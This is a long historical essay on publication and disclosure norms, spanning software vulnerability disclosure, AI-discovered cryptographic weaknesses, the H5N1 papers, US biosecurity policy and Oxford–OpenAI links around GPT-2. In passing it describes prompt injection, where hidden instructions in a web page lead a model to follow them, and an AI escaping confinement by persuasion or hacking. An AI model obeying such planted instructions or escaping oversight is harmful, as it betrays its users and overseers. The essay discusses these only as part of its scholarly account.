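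How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many of them will work on it afterwards, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Nearly all of these factors favour disclosing software flaws. A patch removes the flaw completely and often reaches users automatically over the internet. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so an attacker may well know of a flaw before it is published.

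Outside software, disclosure can help attackers far more than defenders. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He had followed the customs of computer security, but locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. They had a point, since the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand in every building. In the extreme case of nuclear engineering, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country in the 1960s to build a bomb without helping its neighbours to build better shelters.

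Shevlane and Dafoe thought much of AI was more like locks than software, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to fix. In their example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to change. Telling the public to trust nothing would be a poor fix, because people would then also stop believing what is true.

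A common reply is that defenders can use a published model to build a detector for its output, but such detectors have limits. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, reports that when its detector was used to filter the model's articles, those that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. A detector for fake voices would also have to listen to telephone calls, and would sometimes flag real voices.

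They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. The paper makes a convincing case against borrowing conclusions from that field, but its estimate is less convincing because it doesn't measure how often attackers read AI papers or how much harm followed from any release. It also leaves out the other benefits of open science, as they acknowledge, so research could make misuse worse and still be worth publishing.

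Under their framework, a model that finds software flaws produces exactly the kind of knowledge that the security rules were designed for, since there is a vendor to notify and a patch to wait for. The analogy therefore fits the models that developers restricted in 2026 for their hacking ability much better than it fit GPT-2.

### A tradition that both sides could use

Critics of withholding usually call it "security through obscurity", meaning that it relies on an enemy's ignorance instead of a sound defence. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs made an early version of this objection in 1883, when he argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Security researchers later used the same reasoning against vendors who hid flaws instead of repairing them.

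The charge does not quite fit a withheld model. Kerckhoffs was writing about people who keep the design of their own defences secret, whereas a developer that withholds a text generator is keeping back a tool for attack. Secrecy does not take the place of a sound defence if none exists. The objection then rests on the factual claim that determined attackers will soon build the tool anyway. This is sometimes true, but it has to be shown for each model because it depends on what the model costs and who knows how to train it.

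Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, applied the security analogy to GPT-2 within a day of the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). A "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers can use before defenders have had time to prepare, and Howard did not want AI researchers to accept the equivalent. He thought withholding GPT-2 would give everyone perhaps a couple of months before another organisation copied it.

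But Howard also estimated that copying the model would cost only about $100,000. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but the volunteers and small organisations that might build defences could not, so on this view OpenAI was keeping the model from the wrong people. Howard thought both outcomes were bad and did not know which was worse. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who later copied GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking several.

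Both sides could cite computer security, so historians can learn little about motives from the vocabulary alone. Security ideas may well have shaped how OpenAI released GPT-2, with a delay and a warning. They explain less well why OpenAI withheld the model at all, since many people who knew the same tradition thought it should not have.

The security ideas may also have reached AI through Oxford. Howard pointed out that the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which FHI staff helped to write, had recommended that AI researchers identify good practice in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt it where it applied. The report's lead author was working at OpenAI by the time of the GPT-2 decision. If the recommendation influenced that decision, FHI helped bring to AI a norm that began with software vendors and their critics.

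Shevlane and Dafoe, who were both at FHI, rejected the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This is close to the advice in Bostrom's work on the unilateralist's curse, and it asks more of researchers than coordinated disclosure does. A laboratory that reasoned this way would look closer to FHI's thinking than to the approach to disclosure associated with the Bugtraq mailing list.

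### Reporting the flaws of AI systems

AI companies have since copied the practices of vulnerability disclosure more directly. Software firms have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. In 2026 OpenAI added one, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, for problems that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Its scope includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a serious and consistently reproducible problem, according to SecurityWeek.

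The rules had to change because a model may respond differently to the same words, whereas a software flaw usually works every time under the same conditions. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time to qualify. Even so, this fits coordinated disclosure better than GPT-2 did, because the person who finds a problem can report it to a vendor that can change the model or the software around it.

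Public records of such flaws are less complete than those for ordinary software. Security researchers track flaws by CVE numbers, which identify entries in a shared public catalogue. OpenAI generally assigns these numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to those on its own servers. Most people use its models through those servers, so the company can fix many flaws without listing them in the catalogue.

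OpenAI also finds flaws in other people's software. In June 2025 it announced a policy for reporting them, because its systems had already found some that were previously unknown. The revised version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), follows the traditional sequence. A security engineer checks each finding, including automated ones, and the company then reports it privately to the vendor or the volunteers who maintain the program. It usually discloses the flaw publicly only with their consent. Exceptions include evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, a vendor who does not respond or take proper action, and a legal duty to disclose.

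The policy has no fixed deadline, which is a large departure from Project Zero. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to repair. That concern is reasonable when a volunteer suddenly receives dozens of reports. But OpenAI also gives up the pressure of a fixed deadline, which made Microsoft move its fix from February to January. If Arora and colleagues are right, some vendors will be slower without it. OpenAI keeps the right to publish when it judges this to be in the public interest, so it can still threaten a slow vendor, though less predictably.

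Google has stayed closer to the older practice. Its bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, reports flaws through the company's "industry-standard disclosure process", and Google Cloud directs readers to a public list of those it has found. Both companies clearly borrowed from software disclosure, and Oxford's influence isn't needed to explain why. But these rules only cover how flaws are handled, so a company could follow them fully and still release every model it builds.

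### Cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

Mathematical research on encryption is a harder case because it sometimes resembles a software flaw and sometimes a dangerous model. In March 2026 Google's quantum-computing team published an estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a common kind of encryption. No machine that large existed yet. Citing responsible disclosure, the team withheld the designs behind its estimate and published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing why.

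The method answers an old complaint about secrecy, that outsiders cannot check the claim. Ivezic (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, called it arguably a stronger check than ordinary peer review for this type of claim. But it did not keep the designs secret for long, because others reproduced and improved them within two months, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). As with Kaminsky's flaw, researchers who knew an answer existed had a good reason to look for it.

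Google DeepMind took the opposite course in November, when its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to attack 1024-bit RSA with fewer resources. RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, and longer keys make it stronger. The company published the results openly in two papers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the researchers tested one result on a software simulator, using a test problem they had chosen beforehand, and did not attack any working system. The other result was still theoretical.

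The choice fits coordinated disclosure better than it may seem to. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure, so a remedy already existed. American government guidance had long ruled out new signatures with the shorter keys, and another group had tried the same kind of attack in September. Attackers therefore learned relatively little, while anyone still using the shorter keys had a new reason to replace them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this knowledge favoured defence.

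Anthropic had a less settled case later that month. An internal version of its Claude model had produced results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The company shared the results privately with several cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Around the same time, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), roughly what CERT was for software in 1988. According to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*, the group advises on how to disclose such discoveries and whom to notify.

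During the private stage, rumours spread for two weeks, some falsely claiming that RSA had been broken. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, cautioned that a result can astonish cryptographers and still be useless for reading anyone's messages. This proved right. According to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, only one of the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice encryption. CIRG judged that the attack would take more computation than known methods.

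Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, observes that announcing a group meant to calm such episodes had fed the speculation. Knodel advises waiting for the disclosure, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether silence conceals a catastrophe or a modest result. AI laboratories face the same difficulty when they announce that they have withheld a model. The announcement warns defenders, but also draws attention to the danger and shows competitors what is possible.

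A more serious discovery became public on 2 December, when three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use, though they posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, a joint statement published by OpenAI said that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, so the remedy is to move to those standards.

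The National Security Agency (NSA) used the language of coordinated disclosure when it said that the companies had worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" the findings. But there is no single vendor, and replacing a method of encryption takes years. An executive order signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA is also an intelligence service with an interest in reading other countries' messages, which makes it a less neutral recipient than CERT.

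Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies will move their own systems by mid-2027 and will not publish their methods. If they never do, they will have adopted the first half of coordinated disclosure, the private report, without the second, publication. A 90-day delay would make little sense for a repair that may take a decade. But the tradition from Bugtraq to Project Zero offers no argument for permanent secrecy, so anyone defending it would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to nuclear research or to biologists' work with dangerous viruses.

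## The H5N1 papers and the control of dual-use biology

In December 2011 the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked two scientific journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu. The methods came close to being kept secret for good, but both journals had published the papers in full by the following June. American officials then concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund, a form of control that did not apply to a privately funded AI company in 2019.

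### From Asilomar to the biosecurity board

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories whose precautions matched the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that made such precautions a condition of its grants, and committees at each institution checked that researchers followed them. The guidelines were still in use in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) first proposed a replacement, which would cover all biohazards.

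The scientists at Asilomar were worried about accidents, so they discussed how to do the experiments safely, not whether to publish them. Publication became an issue in 2001, when Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would give someone the idea of modifying smallpox in the same way. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In February 2003 the editors of leading journals announced that they would sometimes change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits.

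A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a broader system in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report for the National Research Council. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a disease more transmissible or a vaccine useless. It wanted the existing local committees to do much of the reviewing and left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also called for a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year.

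The NSABB can only advise. In 2005 it supported publishing research on the reconstructed 1918 pandemic influenza virus. In 2007 it defined dual-use research of concern and proposed a way to oversee it, but the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014).

Most of this happened before Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011. AI developers could therefore have learned from biologists, rather than from Oxford, that a true result may be too dangerous to publish. But they would have found few examples of biologists withholding one, since the mousepox and 1918 papers both appeared in full.

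### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Two NIH-funded teams tried to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to predict how flu will behave in people.

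Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called it "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014), and newspapers took the same view. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. Editors and reviewers at both journals recognised that the research could be misused, and the government asked the NSABB what to do.

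The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. On 20 December NIH announced that the health department had agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints this announcement and an article in which the board's members defended their advice. They admitted the advice was "unprecedented" in the life sciences, but thought the possible harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication.

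The government was working on a way to share the details with flu researchers and health officials who had a legitimate need for them, and who might use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

The World Health Organization (WHO) was concerned instead about virus sharing. In May 2011 its members had adopted a hard-won agreement under which countries where bird flu circulates share virus samples and receive benefits in return. On 30 December the WHO warned that the new research must not undermine the agreement. If the United States withheld findings that the countries supplying samples could use, they might reasonably question whether to keep sending them.

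On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that would make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They defended the safety and value of their work but accepted that the public needed time to discuss it. The pause lasted about a year. In February participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva, most of them flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

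The government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions of both papers. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could readily misuse them. They also considered the results more useful for monitoring wild viruses than they had in the autumn, and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and would immediately help someone who wanted to cause harm. They also doubted that health officials could benefit soon, because existing surveillance was too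 slow to detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

In the terms Shevlane and Dafoe later applied to AI, the two groups disagreed about how much attackers would gain from the papers and how quickly defenders could use them. Both groups accepted that scientists should sometimes withhold results. Even the majority said Fouchier should leave out any further information that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties. The reversal is therefore a poor precedent for always publishing.

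Both groups also wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. None existed, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from public health laboratories as well as from terrorists. AI developers can let people use a model without giving them the weights, an option the journals lacked.

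### The Dutch export licence

The health secretary accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, but Dutch officials held that European controls on exporting goods and knowledge useful for weapons applied to Fouchier's paper, and that he needed a licence to send the final version to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic research and said he would submit the paper without a licence, but he soon applied for one under protest. The government granted it at the end of April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

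Erasmus Medical Center took the dispute over the licence to court. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that the licence had been necessary. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the center had needed a licence.

Of the powers involved in the affair, export law comes closest to one a government could use against a private AI laboratory, because it applies regardless of who paid for the research. It would still be hard to use. American export rules, for example, generally exempt information that its owner publishes openly, so they restrict a company that sells a technology to selected foreigners more than one that gives it to everyone.

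### Control moves from papers to grants

The board concluded in March 2012 that institutions should identify dangerous research early, not after the experiments were done, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". By that stage many people may know the result, the researchers' careers depend on it, and the lab already has the virus.

The US government had published a policy based on the same principle the day before the board's vote. It applied to federally funded research that involved at least one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. Officials judged whether the work was dual-use research of concern, weighed its risks and benefits, and could refuse to fund it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out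 that this policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage.

The government has revised its rules repeatedly since then.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Federal agencies review work that combines a listed agent with a listed effect |
| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | The health department reviews proposals to make H5N1 spread between mammals, against seven conditions |
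| September 2014 | Institutional policy | Universities and other recipients of federal money must oversee dual-use work themselves |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| January and December 2017 | Framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | Review depends on what the experiment may produce, whatever virus it starts from; the health department resumes funding |
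| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules covers both dual-use research and pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" work stops while officials write a new policy |
| July 2026 | New policy | A ban on federal funding for such work replaces the earlier policies |

Accidents prompted the 2014 pause. That year federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. The accidents made it easier to imagine an engineered pandemic virus escaping, though none involved one. A group of scientists called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and that its benefits were often impossible to predict.

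Epstein thought the most important condition in the 2013 framework was that the virus could also arise naturally. If a laboratory makes a virus that would not otherwise have existed, a defence against it is of little use unless the virus escapes from that laboratory. The 2017 version instead required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The 2024 policy dropped the condition altogether, which Epstein found hard to explain.

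AI developers sometimes make a similar argument, that a rival would soon have built the same model. But the corresponding condition in biology only made a project eligible. Researchers still had to show that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the question. An AI laboratory that publishes a model merely because others could build it is applying only one of these conditions.

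It is unclear how well the reviews worked. The health department evaluated only four proposals under the 2017 framework in about seven years. Yet when David Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 answers to one question reported research at the respondent's institution that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some answers may have come from the same institution, and Epstein suggests that respondents may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it correctly, most of the relevant work escaped review. Either way, researchers and officials disagreed about what the rules covered.

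### The executive order and the policy of July 2026

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The term covers much harmless work, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, where the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the senior NIH official Anthony Fauci denied it. Epstein explains that Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required special review.

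On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and to replace the policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than a year. Meanwhile, the government paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

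The U.S. Government's new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. If it is unclear whether a project meets this definition, a new independent body must first confirm that it does not. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with a judgment about consequences.

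Some scientists who had wanted stricter oversight were uneasy about that judgment. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told reporters that the policy might be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

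In early December 2026 the change was still incomplete. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November or mid-January. Research already suspended must wait until agencies have issued the guidance and set up the new reviews.

Journals play only a small part in this system. Under the policy, they "should consider" special procedures for risky papers, and editors could consider stricter review. Researchers must also alert a journal before submitting a paper if their approved safety plan requires it. Fifteen years after the dispute over the two H5N1 manuscripts, American biosecurity policy mainly governs who may do an experiment with public money.

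### Applying biology's rules to an AI laboratory

The American biosecurity rules in force in February 2019 gave officials no way to stop OpenAI from publishing GPT-2. The rules worked through federal grants, and OpenAI depended on private money. They covered listed pathogens and potential pandemic viruses, but GPT-2 was a program that wrote text. Universities had local review committees because their grants required them, and OpenAI had no such obligation. Even the NSABB could only have offered advice, as it did to *Science* and *Nature*.

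Epstein notes that the executive branch cannot extend its rules to privately funded work without authority from Congress, so the White House could not have closed the gap alone. The 2026 policy has the same weakness even for viruses. Universities that take federal money must report risky work that others pay for, but the policy only strongly encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow similar procedures. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

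The 2026 policy also leaves most AI research unrestricted. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign person, institution or country that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make a designed organism that would meet the policy's definitions. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Biological rules are stricter than ever, but as of 2026 they give the government no general power over the release of a model.

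The timing also differed. By 2019 American biologists had spent seven years moving oversight to the beginning of research. An AI laboratory that copied them would have reviewed a model before training it and perhaps decided not to build it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and then asked what to publish, roughly as the NSABB did with the finished H5N1 research in December 2011. If OpenAI was imitating biology, it copied an emergency measure that biologists had already abandoned in the H5N1 case and generally considered too late.

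### Scholars on the comparison

Some scholars think AI can still learn from these rules. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone looked to biosafety and other fields for practices that machine-learning researchers might adopt, but they did not recommend a particular release policy. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis went further and proposed applying the framework for dual-use research of concern to language models, with new criteria suited to them.

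Their proposal would address the lack of a list, since someone could specify dangerous model abilities as the 2012 policy specified dangerous effects on pathogens. It is less clear who would enforce the proposal. Biologists accept review partly because their funders require it, and a company that pays for its own research has no equivalent reason to accept a reviewer's refusal.

Berg, who had organised the Asilomar meeting, doubted in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that scientists could easily repeat its success. In the 1970s most researchers in the field worked at public institutions and could speak freely, but by 2008 many worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. His point about biology applies at least as strongly to AI in 2019, when a few companies and privately funded laboratories were building the largest language models.

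Another objection draws on *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can judge a model's safety apart from how people use it. A model that writes a polite email for a business can write much the same email for a fraudster. They were criticising attempts to make models safe in isolation, not biological rules, but their argument makes a list of dangerous models look less sensible than a list of dangerous viruses. The argument is weaker for a model that gives expert help with making a pathogen, because fewer people have an innocent use for such help.

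Shevlane and Dafoe contrast viruses that have no vaccine with software flaws that can be patched quickly. Their contrast suggests that AI researchers who expect a harm to be as hard to repair as the spread of such a virus have better reasons for long restraint than they could find in computer security. This would justify adopting the biologists' caution, even though nobody could copy their institutions.

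### Routes from biology to AI

AI researchers knew about these debates. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, a choice of venue that recalled the biologists' 1975 meeting. Participants drew up 23 principles for AI, none of which covered when a developer should withhold a model. The event therefore shows that people in AI admired the biologists' example, but not that they had taken a publication norm from it.

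OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 is more direct evidence. In it, the company named biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated responsible publication, so it knew of the biological precedent. The biological explanation therefore passes what process tracing calls a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable but which doesn't confirm it. A company that had decided to withhold a model for other reasons would also have wanted respectable precedents. Shevlane and Dafoe found that the wider debate borrowed its concepts heavily from computer security, which makes biology look like the smaller influence, at least on how people argued.

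Biology may have influenced AI release restraint more through Oxford than directly. The 2016 paper on the unilateralist's curse opens with scientists who have accidentally made HIV airborne and must decide whether to publish. Most of them think it too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference and the details spread. The example shows FHI researchers turning a problem familiar to biologists into a general argument that an AI laboratory could apply, though it does not prove that the H5N1 dispute inspired the theory.

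Gregory Lewis and colleagues, several of them at FHI, published *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* in *Risk Analysis* shortly before the GPT-2 decision. Co-author Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, later criticised the 2026 policy as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. People who worried about dangerous information evidently did not all favour the same controls.

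Bostrom's phrase has since entered official biology policy. Under the 2026 policy, the serious consequences to be prevented "could include an information hazard", though the policy neither defines the term nor cites anyone for it. The term probably came to biology from Oxford, whereas the caution itself may have reached AI from biology through Oxford.

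## The documented links between Oxford and OpenAI, 2014–2018

OpenAI staff attended a workshop in Oxford in 2017 and helped FHI researchers write a report on the misuse of AI, a year before the company withheld GPT-2. This contact makes influence possible but does not prove it. A historian also has to check whether OpenAI's leaders wanted to publish less before the workshop, and whether their reasons were the ones the Oxford researchers had given.

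Elon Musk and Sam Altman knew of Bostrom's work before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, a few weeks after it came out, and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the book on his blog the following February. But *Superintelligence* is mainly about how to control a machine far more capable than people. Bostrom dealt with the dangers of publishing in three papers.

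### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the dangers of true information partly by how the information is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, because a skilled person who learns that something is possible can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which helps a person who wants to do harm choose among countless methods. Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it by suggesting that it is valuable.

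Under these categories, a model's weights would be a data hazard, the paper describing the method an idea hazard, and a press release about a model too dangerous to publish an attention hazard. Bostrom's own "artificial intelligence hazard" was the danger that a very intelligent program would talk or hack its way out of confinement, not that strangers would misuse a program that follows instructions.

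He did not recommend secrecy either. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because knowledge usually brings larger benefits, and he warned that policies restricting information had often served special interests. He ended with two possible responses, being more selective about which knowledge to pursue or committing to free inquiry, and did not choose between them, so an AI laboratory could cite the paper in support of either.

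Bostrom took his most serious examples from biology and nuclear physics. He pointed out that the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were public while DNA synthesis machines were improving and becoming easier to obtain. The bird-flu dispute came too late to have given him the idea of information hazards, because his 2009 draft of *Information Hazards* already has the title and the definition. He drew much less on computer security. The paper discusses computer viruses and worms as threats to information systems, but none of its 70 references is about when to disclose a software flaw.

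### The unilateralist's curse

The second paper is about groups. Suppose four laboratories have each built the same model, and publishing it would do harm, scored as −1. None of them knows the true value, so each estimates it, and they get −2.1, −1.3, −0.8 and +0.2. The average is exactly right, and three of the laboratories decide not to publish. The fourth thinks publication would do a little good, so it publishes, and the harm occurs despite the others' caution.

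Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed how quickly this problem grows with the size of the group. In their model the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a single laboratory has about a 16 per cent chance of judging a value of −1 to be positive. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent for four laboratories and 82 per cent for ten, using the same calculation as in the earlier example of twenty. The outcome is bad because the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, even though none of them is selfish or biased towards publishing.

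Members who cannot decide together should each require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting alone. In one version of the model, where an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, each of two members should act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54. With four members, the threshold is 1. One of four laboratories following this rule would not publish on an estimate of +0.2, even if it could not contact the other three.

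The argument takes its structure from economics. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner has probably overestimated that value, which economists call the winner's curse. The argument again draws little on computer security. Its examples include the airborne HIV of the opening, the spread of altered genes through wild populations, the magazine that worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and the landowner who released rabbits in Australia.

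*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues against its conclusion and points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded they had found no clear support for their principle when they considered how it would have worked in the past. The objection matters for AI because the example of the four laboratories assumes that publication is harmful. If publication would usually be good, a rule that makes everyone more cautious also prevents useful releases.

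*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an FHI working paper, set out the argument before OpenAI existed. The documents that follow are therefore a fair test of whether anyone at OpenAI used it.

### Sutskever's email of January 2016

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory with openness in its name. Six days after its launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questioned the wisdom of that openness in a post titled "Should AI Be Open?". If AI might become as dangerous as OpenAI's founders feared, he saw little sense in giving it to everyone, including careless people.

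Someone sent the post to Musk, and on 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. He summarised the concern as a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves very rapidly once it reaches a certain level. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe one first.

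Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building advanced AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and said it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered, "Yup."

OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission, and chose emails that helped its case. But Sutskever wrote this one in private, three years before GPT-2, and gave an unflattering reason for openness. The email is good evidence that, within a month of founding the company, OpenAI's leaders already expected to publish less.

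The link to Oxford is indirect, because Sutskever was answering Alexander rather than Bostrom. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the idea of a sudden takeoff widely known, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, had discussed it for years before the book. Sutskever could have learned of the idea from Bostrom, from Yudkowsky, or only from Alexander.

Evidence from Musk v. OpenAI in 2026 would add to this only if it showed who had persuaded Sutskever. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken promises to run it as a charity. Openness was relevant, but neither side needed to prove where the worry about openness had come from.

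### Bostrom's case for and against openness

The third paper, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, addresses almost the same question as the email. It describes OpenAI as "recently announced", so Bostrom was probably still writing it when Sutskever sent his reply. The paper was circulating by August 2016, and *Global Policy* published it in 2017.

Bostrom firmly favoured openness in the near term, concluding that from this perspective "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". Extra copies of software cost almost nothing, so publishing it makes the benefits easy to spread. Laboratories that let researchers publish can also recruit better people, a point Sutskever made too.

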